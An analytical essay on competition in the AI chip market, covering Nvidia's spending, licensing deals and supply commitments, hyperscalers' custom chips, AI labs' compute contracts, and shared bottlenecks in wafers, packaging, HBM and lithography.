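*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), by the economist John Sutton, explains why a bigger market often doesn't make room for many companies, even when fixed costs are small relative to its size. A chip might cost $500 million to develop, for example, in a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Take a market in which customers spend S in total and N equal firms compete. In a standard model of competition, each earns S/N² before its fixed cost F. New firms enter until that profit only just covers the fixed cost:

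S/N² = F, so N = √(S/F)

If F stays the same, a market 100 times larger supports ten times as many firms, and concentration falls.

Sutton's point was that F need not stay the same. In some industries a firm can win customers by spending more on research or advertising. When the market grows, a better product brings in more money, so the leading firms spend more on improving it, and a newcomer has to match them. Suppose that making a product k times better costs k^β times as much. In a simple version of Sutton's model, the number of firms then follows from

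N + 1/N = 2 + β/2

The number of firms the market has room for does not depend on its size. If doubling quality quadruples the cost (β = 2), there is room for between two and three firms. If it costs 16 times as much (β = 4), there is room for between three and four.

The research budgets fit the argument in part. Equibles reproduces Nvidia's figures for the two earlier quarters in this table:

| Company and quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Research and development ($ billion) | Share of revenue (%) |
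|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, to October 2024 | 35.1 | 3.39 | 9.7 |
| Nvidia, to October 2025 | 57.0 | 4.71 | 8.3 |
| Nvidia, to July 2026 | 96.2 | 7.05 | 7.3 |
| Cerebras, to September 2026 | 0.231 | 0.178 | 77 |

As Sutton's argument predicts, Nvidia's research spending has more than doubled in less than two years, which puts the standard further out of reach of small companies. The latest or planned funding rounds of Tenstorrent, SambaNova, Etched and MatX total $3.7 billion. If the four companies spent all of it on research, they would match about seven weeks of Nvidia's research budget, although that budget also covers networking, games, cars and robots.

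But the simple model also predicts that research spending stays a constant share of revenue, while Nvidia's has fallen as a share. A bigger problem is that the model predicts firms will enter until none makes an unusual profit, yet Nvidia kept 66 percent of its revenue as operating profit in the July quarter. Rising research costs alone can't explain a profit that high. Either other barriers protect Nvidia, or entry is still under way and profits will fall as chips from Google, Amazon and others arrive in volume.

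Sutton's later work offers startups some hope. A market can support many firms despite heavy research spending if it splits into segments and a lead in one segment is little help in another. Very fast inference might be such a segment, and so might chips for phones and cars.

### The Groq agreement

Nvidia can also spend its money on its challengers, and in December 2025 it paid for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff were joining Nvidia, but Groq (2025) announced that it would remain independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and keep running its cloud service.

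Many accounts call Nvidia's deal with Groq a $20 billion acquisition. Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia expands AI empire with Groq licensing deal, poaching startup's top execs* traces that description to a CNBC report that neither company confirmed. Nvidia's annual report gives a lower price of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Pay for the staff who moved to Nvidia may account for some of the $3 billion difference.

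Although Nvidia only bought a licence from Groq and hired staff, it recorded $14.4 billion of the price as goodwill, which companies normally record only when they take over a business. It recorded another $2.5 billion as developed technology. Goodwill covers what a buyer pays beyond the assets it can value separately, and here that presumably includes a trained team. Nvidia's licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still license the same technology to others, but they would not get the people who designed it.

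US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia in March that the deal appeared to be structured to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia could easily afford the $17 billion, which is about 26 days of its profit in the July quarter. Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Absorbs Another Rival for $20B, Boosting Decentralized AI* puts Groq's value at $6.9 billion in its last funding round, three months before the deal. The $17 billion is about two and a half times that.

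A deal at such a price removes a rival, but it also gives investors a reason to fund the next one, since a startup can make them money without winning much of the market. The result could be a steady supply of new chip companies and little change in Nvidia's share.

### Supply commitments and customer financing

Nvidia also orders components and manufacturing capacity far in advance. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that these purchase commitments had reached $390 billion by late October, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. About $203 billion falls due in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027, and Nvidia may pay suppliers in advance to help them expand.

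A supplier with limited capacity has good reason to serve such a customer first. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports that the capacity set aside for Nvidia at Kinsus, a Taiwanese firm that makes the bases on which chips sit, is set to grow to more than 3.5 times its present level. A startup with a billion dollars can't make a comparable promise. Still, some of Nvidia's money pays for capacity that wouldn't otherwise exist, so the commitments don't simply take supply away from others. They are also a risk for Nvidia, which owes the money even if demand falls.

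Nvidia's investments in its customers are more controversial. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) describes criticism of Nvidia's "circular" deals, in which it invests in companies such as OpenAI and CoreWeave that also buy its chips. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier and more than three times what it spent on research in the same six months.

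High margins make it much easier for Nvidia than for a startup to invest in its customers. At a gross margin of 75 percent, $100 of Nvidia hardware costs $25 to make. Nvidia could put $40 into a customer's shares, sell it the hardware and still be $35 ahead in cash. Cerebras's adjusted hardware margin in the third quarter was 31 percent, so $100 of its hardware would cost $69 to make, and the same $40 investment would leave it $9 short.

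Nvidia also backs customers' debts and leases. In August it guaranteed payments for a complex in Ohio with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that the guarantees will take effect building by building, starting in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. Nvidia's exposure will peak at $105 billion, then fall as OpenAI pays its rent. With some exceptions, the site will house only Nvidia equipment, which shuts rivals out of about six times the capacity Cerebras has secured for the end of 2027.

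The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* reports that Huang, who resigned as chief executive in November 2026 and returned less than two weeks later, has answered that Nvidia is financing genuine demand. Nvidia adds that it has never had to make a payment on its guarantees, but this is weak evidence so far because the largest ones have not yet taken effect.

There is good evidence for Huang's claim. Nvidia can't meet all its orders, and Cerebras, which doesn't have Nvidia's money to lend, is also short of capacity. Less reassuringly, the amount customers owed Nvidia rose by $22.3 billion in the July quarter, to $63.1 billion, growing much faster than sales.

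Even if every customer's demand is genuine and Nvidia isn't inflating its sales, a company that needs compute might have bought it elsewhere if Nvidia hadn't offered the money. AMD makes such offers too. Shan and colleagues describe a rebate for OpenAI, paid in AMD shares, that could reach 105 percent of what OpenAI spends on AMD's chips if the shares do well enough. Startups are thus competing with two companies that can pay customers to buy their chips.

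### What failure proves

The record of these eight startups is too small to show whether a better chip could succeed against Nvidia. Nvidia's software, scale and money may be enough to defeat even a startup with a better chip. It is also possible that the early startups chose the wrong designs or came too soon, and that a better-timed company could succeed. If each of the eight had an independent one-in-ten chance of winning a sizable share of the market, all of them would miss it 43 percent of the time. Even with a one-in-four chance each, all would miss it about 10 percent of the time. The actual outcomes provide less evidence than independent ones would, because the companies faced the same rival and the same changes in models. The record is also incomplete, since the youngest companies have barely started selling.

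Groq's history supports the first reading. On its own, the company never won a noticeable share of the market. Eight months after its agreement with Nvidia, Nvidia announced that an accelerator based on Groq's technology was in full production. The design must have been workable, so Groq probably failed to win share because it lacked Nvidia's customers, software and supply contracts.

Cerebras fits the second reading better. It has stuck to its dinner-plate-sized chip for about a decade, and its large orders came only when demand changed and OpenAI wanted fast inference. Nvidia's existing dominance didn't prevent the sale.

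Graphcore may have struggled because its chip was wrong for language models, or because it ran short of money before its software was ready. The roughly $700 million it raised as an independent company would pay for nine days of research at Nvidia.

Some of the chips may also never have been better overall. Reading memory quickly or doing more calculations per watt helps with only part of the job. Few startups have published results on a workload like AgentX, which has long histories and hundreds of simultaneous users. On such a workload, poor cache management can erase a fast chip's advantage.

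The evidence suggests that startups that tried to replace Nvidia's GPUs across the board faced barriers that a better chip alone was unlikely to overcome. Those that offered one clear advantage to a customer willing to pay for it had a real chance if they lasted long enough. Etched and MatX will be a useful test because they designed their chips for language models from the start. If they too fail to sell in volume by about 2030, bad timing will be a much weaker explanation.

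### Coding agents and the software barrier

AI agents that write code could lower the software barrier. Porting a kernel suits them well because an agent can compare the new kernel's output with the Nvidia version's, measure its speed and try again. Much of the best serving software is open source, so agents can also study the improvements Nvidia's engineers have made. By July 2026, AMD's work on this was prominent enough that Shan and colleagues put "Agentic Kernel Generation" in their article's subtitle. They once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, but now rate its chances as meaningful.

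The bugs that AgentX exposed suggest that the rest of the work is harder to automate. One fault in SGLang put parts of the KV cache in the wrong place. In a test with prompts of 127,500 tokens, the system found the fact hidden in the prompt in only 2 of 128 cases, though it would have scored well on a speed test. Another fault, in a library that stores the cache outside the GPU, appeared only in long runs with many requests and a nearly full memory. An agent needs hours on a large cluster of the new chips to find such problems, and a startup may barely have a cluster that size.

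Nvidia can also use coding agents, so its software will keep improving too. Startups would still gain if both sides' software came close to the limits of their hardware, because software can only recover so much speed from a given chip. Porting a model in days instead of months would also help startups support new models on release day. But faster porting would not change the $390 billion of supply that Nvidia has reserved or the customers it can afford to finance.

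## Chips designed by Nvidia's largest customers

Nvidia's own customers threaten its business far more than startups do. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips made up 77 percent of the compute that came from designers other than Nvidia. Some of this business was never Nvidia's, since Google started on the TPU more than a decade ago. Custom chips also earned substantial revenue long before startups' chips did. In *Broadcom’s Google TPU Revenue Explosion, Networking Boom, VMWare Integration* (August 2023), Patel, Nishball and Xie ranked Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, second to Nvidia in AI chip revenue. They expected no other company to earn even $1 billion that year from chips that run language models.

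### Why large buyers could enter

Google built the TPU for its own growing workload, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026), so it didn't have to persuade anyone to buy it. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that volume, fixed costs are small per chip, and a development cost of $500 million comes to $625 each.

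Google also controls the software. A company that runs its own models needs kernels only for those models, rather than for every new open model on release day, and it can adjust a model to suit the chip. Much of this advantage disappears when the company sells chips to outsiders, who bring their own models and habits. SemiAnalysis reports that Google is now developing TorchTPU, software for outside users.

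A hyperscaler can also afford a bad chip, and a weak generation of Trainium would not threaten Amazon's survival. The company expects to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, and its cloud division, AWS, earned $17.8 billion in operating income in the third quarter, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026). The spending strains even Amazon, whose free cash flow over the past year was minus $42.4 billion, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026).

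Hyperscalers can also get outside help with the engineering. Broadcom helps Google with design and coordinates production. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, gets help from Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. Google has also brought in MediaTek for one of its newest TPUs, so its design partners now compete with each other. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that Broadcom was shipping its version ahead of MediaTek's, even though MediaTek's was started earlier.

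Custom accelerators brought in 73 percent of Broadcom's $16.7 billion in AI chip revenue in the quarter to early August, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). That is about $12.2 billion, more than 50 times Cerebras's total third-quarter sales. Broadcom also works on OpenAI's and Meta's chips, so custom chips are less independent of one another than they appear from the list of designers.

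Money and internal demand are not always enough for a company to make its own chips at large scale. Microsoft and Meta have both. Microsoft launched its Maia 200 in January 2026 and Meta announced four chips in March, according to The Daily Upside's *In AI Chip Race, Nvidia’s Biggest Customers Become Competitors*. But Epoch AI finds that the two companies make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. Google's head start probably explains much of the gap.

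### Google's TPU

Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU, comes close to Nvidia's Blackwell in its published specifications. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives Ironwood's peak speed as 4.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, against about 5 quadrillion for Blackwell. Each Ironwood chip has 192 gigabytes of HBM, and one system can link 9,216 chips.

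Google has since split the line into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Tan says the 8i matches or beats Nvidia's Rubin GPU, but the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* don't support that in a chip-to-chip comparison. The 8i has as much HBM as a Rubin but reads it at 8.6 terabytes per second instead of 22, and its peak 4-bit throughput is about a fifth of Rubin's. Tan could still be right about performance per dollar, or about the work Google mostly does, but his word is weak evidence because Broadcom earns money on every TPU.

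Somala and You find that the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The average chip shipped in the third quarter was equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, compared with 2.3 for Ironwood. The shipments therefore probably included some of the newer chips, which fits Tan's statement that production shipments of the 8i had begun.

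Until recently, outsiders could only rent TPUs through Google's cloud. Google now sells the hardware too, although it keeps most of it for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Google claims nearly 100 TPU customers, including Apple, Meta and Oracle. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that TPU sales will grow from $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion in 2028, not counting rentals through Google Cloud, according to The Straits Times. That would be an elevenfold rise in two years, so I would treat the estimate as a sign of what investors hope for.

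### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon said it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Each has about two-thirds of an H100's peak performance, so together they equal roughly 920,000 H100s. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Half of the Trainium2 chips, about 700,000, were at one Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. Trainium's success had therefore depended largely on one customer, in which Amazon is also an investor.

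Amazon's chip business is on pace for more than $25 billion in annual revenue and is at least doubling each year (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). That figure includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor, as well as Amazon's Trainium accelerators. Amazon plans to offer Trainium more widely in late 2027, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has raised the possibility of selling it to data centers that Amazon doesn't run.

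### What OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered

In July, Air Street Press counted 26 gigawatts for OpenAI: 10 for Nvidia systems, 10 for Broadcom's custom chips and 6 for AMD's GPUs. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, Huang announced in August that OpenAI had committed to 12 gigawatts by 2030. If all 12 are for Nvidia systems and replace the earlier 10, the non-Nvidia share falls from 62 to 57 percent.

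Broadcom has started shipping Jalapeno, OpenAI's first custom chip, and expects OpenAI to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of it in 2027. In November, OpenAI agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD capacity for six years from the cloud company TensorWave, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* describes the deal as a step in OpenAI's existing partnership with AMD, so the 457 megawatts shouldn't be added to that partnership's 6 gigawatts. OpenAI has also agreed to buy another $100 billion of computing from AWS over eight years, which a count in gigawatts excludes.

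Air Street Press's 6 gigawatts for Anthropic are badly out of date. Broadcom plans to deliver 1 gigawatt of TPUs to Anthropic in 2026 and 5 in 2027, with perhaps another 10 in 2028. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing gives most of its contracts in dollars. Grouping the deals listed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) by chip gives this split:

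| Chips | Suppliers | Amount ($ billion) | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs | Broadcom, Google and other TPU providers | 401–426 | 51–53 |
| Nvidia GPUs | SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda | 251 | 31–32 |
| Trainium and other chips at AWS | Amazon | At least 110 | 14 |
| AMD GPUs | AMD | Over 20 | About 3 |

The total combines minimums, maximums and estimates. It is only a rough guide to computing power because it also combines leases of bare equipment with cloud contracts that include power and buildings. Later filings have raised some of the amounts. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum owed to Google at $121.3 billion, about $7 billion more than in the table.

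The Nvidia share is also the least firm, because Anthropic can cancel its largest deal for Nvidia chips on 90 days' notice from early 2027. That deal, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, is worth up to $120.5 billion, and without it Nvidia's share would be about a fifth. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses their capacity.

Anthropic can spread its work across different chips because it spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable one. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the software covers Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

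### From contracts to working machines

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of working capacity, about a fourteenth of the 26 gigawatts it later had under contract. Nearly all of the working capacity ran on Nvidia chips, but OpenAI's orders are mostly for other companies' chips. Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, according to an OpenAI memo to investors, and Trainium2 probably accounted for around half of that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that each company will reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

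Orders can stall for several reasons. Tan expects Broadcom to ship $350 billion of AI chips in two years but worries that customers won't have buildings ready for them. Anthropic's access to capacity under an earlier TPU deal depends on its commercial performance, according to a Broadcom filing described in Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*. Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders.

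Lenders see an extra risk in custom chips. If Anthropic stopped paying, someone would have to find a new user for its TPUs, and fewer companies can use a TPU than an Nvidia GPU. Broadcom has therefore backed a $63 billion deal in which a new company, financed by banks and Blackstone, buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, if Anthropic defaulted and the equipment sold for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding debt, Broadcom would pay the difference. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion. Broadcom's maximum exposure is about $43 billion. Nvidia's rivals have thus had to help finance their customers, as Nvidia does, in addition to making competing chips.

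### Who owns the compute

More companies now design AI chips, but ownership of compute has become more concentrated. The five largest hyperscalers held 71 percent of the compute tracked by Epoch AI at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and TPUs provided almost 4 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nvidia supplied most of the compute the other four owned. All Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

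The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. Without Google's TPUs, the five would own about 10 million of the remaining 16 million, or 64 percent. This calculation overstates the effect of custom chips, because Google would surely have bought other chips if it had had no TPUs. The hyperscalers' ability to spend hundreds of billions of dollars affects concentration more than their choice of chips does.

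Ownership of AI compute is still much less concentrated than chip design. Google owns about 25 percent and Meta about 10. If the other three hyperscalers own 12 percent each and many small owners share the rest, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for ownership is around 1,200, compared with 4,800 for design. Unequal shares among those three would raise the index somewhat.

AI labs rent computing power from companies that compete with them, a problem the index does not measure. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first and could learn about its plans from its orders. In response, it has a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide and manage data centers and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Tan expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to become hyperscalers. That could reduce the share of the current five, but it would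 add only two large owners. It would also make ownership harder to measure, because a finance company may legally own chips that only Anthropic can use.

### Whether custom chips will end Nvidia's dominance

Omdia analysts expect custom chips to outsell GPUs in units as soon as 2028, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*. Even if they are right, Nvidia could still supply most of the compute, because its chips tend to be more powerful. In the current generation, a million Rubin GPUs have about the same peak 4-bit throughput as 5 million TPU 8i chips.

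Nvidia's sales are still growing. Its data center revenue rose from $15 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $115.3 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI, and it now brings in nearly that much in a single quarter. The usual explanation is that in a growing market, competitors can sell more without Nvidia selling less. Juniewicz and You estimate that the market, measured in computing power, grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so Nvidia's share could drop from 65 percent to 26 percent in a year without any fall in the compute it ships.

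The arithmetic is correct, but it is about Nvidia's sales, and dominance depends on market share. Nvidia could double its revenue and still lose its dominance. Better evidence against the claim is that Nvidia's share of compute held steady through 2025 while TPU shipments rose sharply.

This may be changing, judging by revenue. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI revenue for the quarter ending around the end of October, more than triple the figure a year earlier. That is 20 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue for nearly the same months, up from less than 14 percent. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double in each of the next two fiscal years. If Nvidia's data center revenue also keeps doubling, the ratio will stay at 20 percent. If Nvidia's growth slows to 50 percent a year, the ratio will reach about 36 percent after two years. Nvidia would still be by far the largest designer, but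 it would no longer be the only serious choice for a very large buyer.

Some of the demand for custom chips may also exist because Nvidia can't fill all its orders. Most companies that design their own chips still buy its GPUs, and if supply caught up, some customers might go back to the platform they know. For now, neither Nvidia nor the makers of custom chips can expand faster than their common suppliers allow. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2025) puts TSMC's share of wafer production for the ten largest makers of custom AI chips at close to 99 percent.

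### What a startup can copy

A startup can hire a design partner, limit itself to a few models and look for one large customer before it makes chips in volume. Cerebras has done much of this with OpenAI. Software like Anthropic's could also help, because a lab that already divides its work among several kinds of chip can try a new one on a single job without moving the rest.

No startup has Google's internal demand for chips. Google can use a mediocre TPU for its own services and improve the next one, while a startup has to sell its first chip to customers who can choose other chips. A startup also can't offer lenders a $43 billion guarantee. Lenders would have more reason to ask a startup for a guarantee, because its chips would be even harder than TPUs to lease to a second user.

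The largest buyers can also commission their own chips instead of buying from startups. OpenAI plans 1.3 gigawatts of its Jalapeno chip in 2027, nearly twice the data center capacity Cerebras has secured for all its customers by the end of that year. That leaves startups with buyers who are too small to pay for their own chip but could share the development cost of someone else's. Google already sells TPUs to such companies, and Amazon plans to widen access to Trainium in late 2027.

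## The factories, packaging and memory that rivals share

More chip designers don't necessarily mean more suppliers, because most designers use the same manufacturer. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon designed 97 percent of the compute that Voronoi counted for the last quarter of 2025, and TSMC makes the main chips of all four, though Google orders through Broadcom, according to Epoch AI. Huawei designed the other 3 percent and relies mostly on SMIC, China's largest foundry. Concentration for this set of chips, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is therefore about 4,800 by designer and about 9,400 by manufacturer. If half of Nvidia's sales shifted to Google, the designer figure would drop to about 4,100 and the manufacturer figure wouldn't change.

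An accelerator with HBM needs a processor, a place on a packaging line and memory. The scarcest of these sets the output:

accelerators finished = smallest of (processors delivered, packages available, HBM delivered ÷ HBM per accelerator)

Say a startup gets enough wafers for 100,000 accelerators, packaging for 60,000 and HBM for 30,000. It can sell 30,000, and it has paid for 70,000 processors that it can't yet finish.

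### Wafers

TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC had 5.4 percent. TSMC's share was 64.4 percent in 2024 and 69.9 percent in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). These figures cover all contract chipmaking, including cheap parts for power supplies, so they understate TSMC's share of AI accelerator production. Even for the whole foundry market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration has risen from about 4,300 in 2024 to about 5,350.

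Accelerators mostly use TSMC's newer manufacturing processes, such as 5nm, 3nm and 2nm (lower numbers are newer). In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new process takes more than five years to develop and bring to high-volume production. The next generation, A14, takes five to seven years.

Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's advanced capacity goes mainly to Nvidia and Apple, although Amazon's chip unit has recently gained more of the 3nm supply. In a June report described in UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*, a brokerage expects TSMC to fall 15 to 20 percent short of demand in 2027.

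TSMC can repeat a process it has mastered much faster than anyone can develop a new one. In October it announced another 3nm plant in Tainan, which it expects to be in production in the first half of 2028, according to UDN. That would take less than two years, while a newcomer would need five or more. TSMC is also converting 5nm equipment to 3nm and expects to more than double its 2nm capacity in 2027. It is building and equipping about 20 plants at once, up from the usual four or five, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

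### Advanced packaging

Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. The research firm DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end cloud accelerators to ship in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent of them, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. DIGITIMES estimates that customers will want 2.165 million CoWoS wafers from TSMC, or roughly one for every ten accelerators. A startup shipping 100,000 accelerators would need about 10,000 wafers, less than half a percent of that demand. TSMC could fit in an order that small, but it could also fill larger customers' orders first.

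Nvidia is the largest customer for TSMC's CoWoS packaging, and its rivals use the same packaging lines. Broadcom and MediaTek, Google's TPU partners, will together need about 393,000 wafers in 2027, or 18 percent. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of the capacity to grow in 2027 and Nvidia's to shrink.

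Estimates of future capacity differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives just over 106,000 wafers a month for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) estimates 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), so TSMC can expand packaging faster than it can build a new wafer plant.

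Packages are also getting bigger, which uses up part of the new capacity. TSMC now produces packages 5.5 times as large as the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and plans packages about 14 times that area for 2028, according to UDN. A wafer holds about two-fifths as many of the larger packages, though each can carry more processors and memory.

Packaging is the step where large buyers are closest to having a second supplier. DIGITIMES expects Intel to use its EMIB process to package some of Amazon's Trainium 3 chips from the first half of 2027 and Google's TPU v9 from early 2028. TecnoAndroid puts the capacity of EMIB-T, the version for the TPU, at the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2028, about a sixth of TSMC's capacity. The packaging contractors ASE and Amkor are also growing, mainly by packaging general-purpose processors for AMD and Nvidia.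 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed the competition from EMIB because extra packaging capacity elsewhere lets TSMC sell more wafers.

### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (the total is 101 because of rounding), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). These shares give an index of about 3,900, lower than the foundry index. They can also change quickly. SK Hynix had 58 percent a quarter earlier, and Samsung gained 12 percentage points in those three months. Nvidia has approved all three companies' HBM4, the newest generation, so it can move orders between them much more easily than it could leave TSMC.

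The bank UBS expects HBM capacity to grow 77 percent in 2027. Herald Business' *AMD to pack 50% more HBM into AI chips than Nvidia* (2026) gives its forecast of who will want the memory. The last column below combines the two forecasts, assuming that the makers sell everything they can produce:

| Buyer | Share of demand in 2026 (%) | Share of demand in 2027 (%) | Volume in 2027 compared with 2026 |
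|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 60 | 41 | 1.2 times |
| Google | 18 | 30 | 3.0 times |
| AMD | 7 | 13 | 3.3 times |
| All others | 15 | 16 | 1.9 times |

The last row includes the startups that use HBM, along with Amazon and Microsoft. Supply for that group would nearly double, so the three largest buyers would still leave some HBM for the others. But a startup would have to compete for it with some of the richest companies in the world.

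Much of the memory supply is already under contract. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted, supply-limited business* (Hsiao, 2026). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, says the company has "very clear visibility" into its HBM allocation for 2027, after years of work with its memory suppliers.

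A new memory plant usually takes two years or more to build and equip. Micron has moved up first shipments from a new site in Taiwan from late 2027 to mid-2027, and its packaging plant in Singapore should add HBM capacity in the first half of that year. Micron still expects the memory shortage to last beyond 2027, according to *삼성 이어 마이크론도 "HBM4 매출 10억弗 돌파"* (김, 2026).

### Lithography machines

Foundries and memory makers print their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026), so the index for this step is 10,000. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for $4.59 billion, or about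 $270 million each. Memory makers accounted for 46 percent of its equipment sales. An EUV machine that goes to a memory plant isn't available to a foundry, so relieving a shortage of memory can prolong a shortage of foundry capacity.

ASML plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and again in 2028, or 69 percent in all. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says this won't meet demand in either year, and that the first phase of a large new site won't be ready until 2029. Upgrades to machines already in use will bring some extra output sooner. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that ASML now asks for sizeable down payments. Some chipmakers already want to order machines for 2030, so a new foundry would join a long queue.

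### How suppliers choose among customers

TSMC is raising its prices, but not by nearly enough to balance supply and demand. Wei told analysts that customers couldn't survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase. TSMC therefore has to decide how many wafers each customer gets, and a startup can't get a few thousand just by outbidding Nvidia.

TSMC starts with its customers' forecasts and then lowers them. Wei believes each customer is being honest, but the forecasts can't all come true. To avoid making chips that end up in storage, TSMC checks the progress of the data centers meant to house them. Amazon can point to a building with a power supply, while a startup that hasn't sold its first chip has little to show.

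Advance commitments like Nvidia's $390 billion also give a customer a strong claim on capacity. Cerebras had no such protection when it filed to go public in 2026. It bought manufacturing and components through individual purchase orders, without commitments on capacity or volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*. TSMC was its only source of wafers and had not promised it long-term supply, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the filing. Cerebras warned investors in its prospectus that competitors might have priority access to suppliers.

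In August, Cerebras (2026) announced that it had secured the TSMC wafers it needed to keep growing. So a startup without Nvidia's scale can get wafers, at least if it has $25 billion of contracted work. TSMC also has reasons to treat small customers well, since some will become large and a foundry with many buyers depends less on any one of them.

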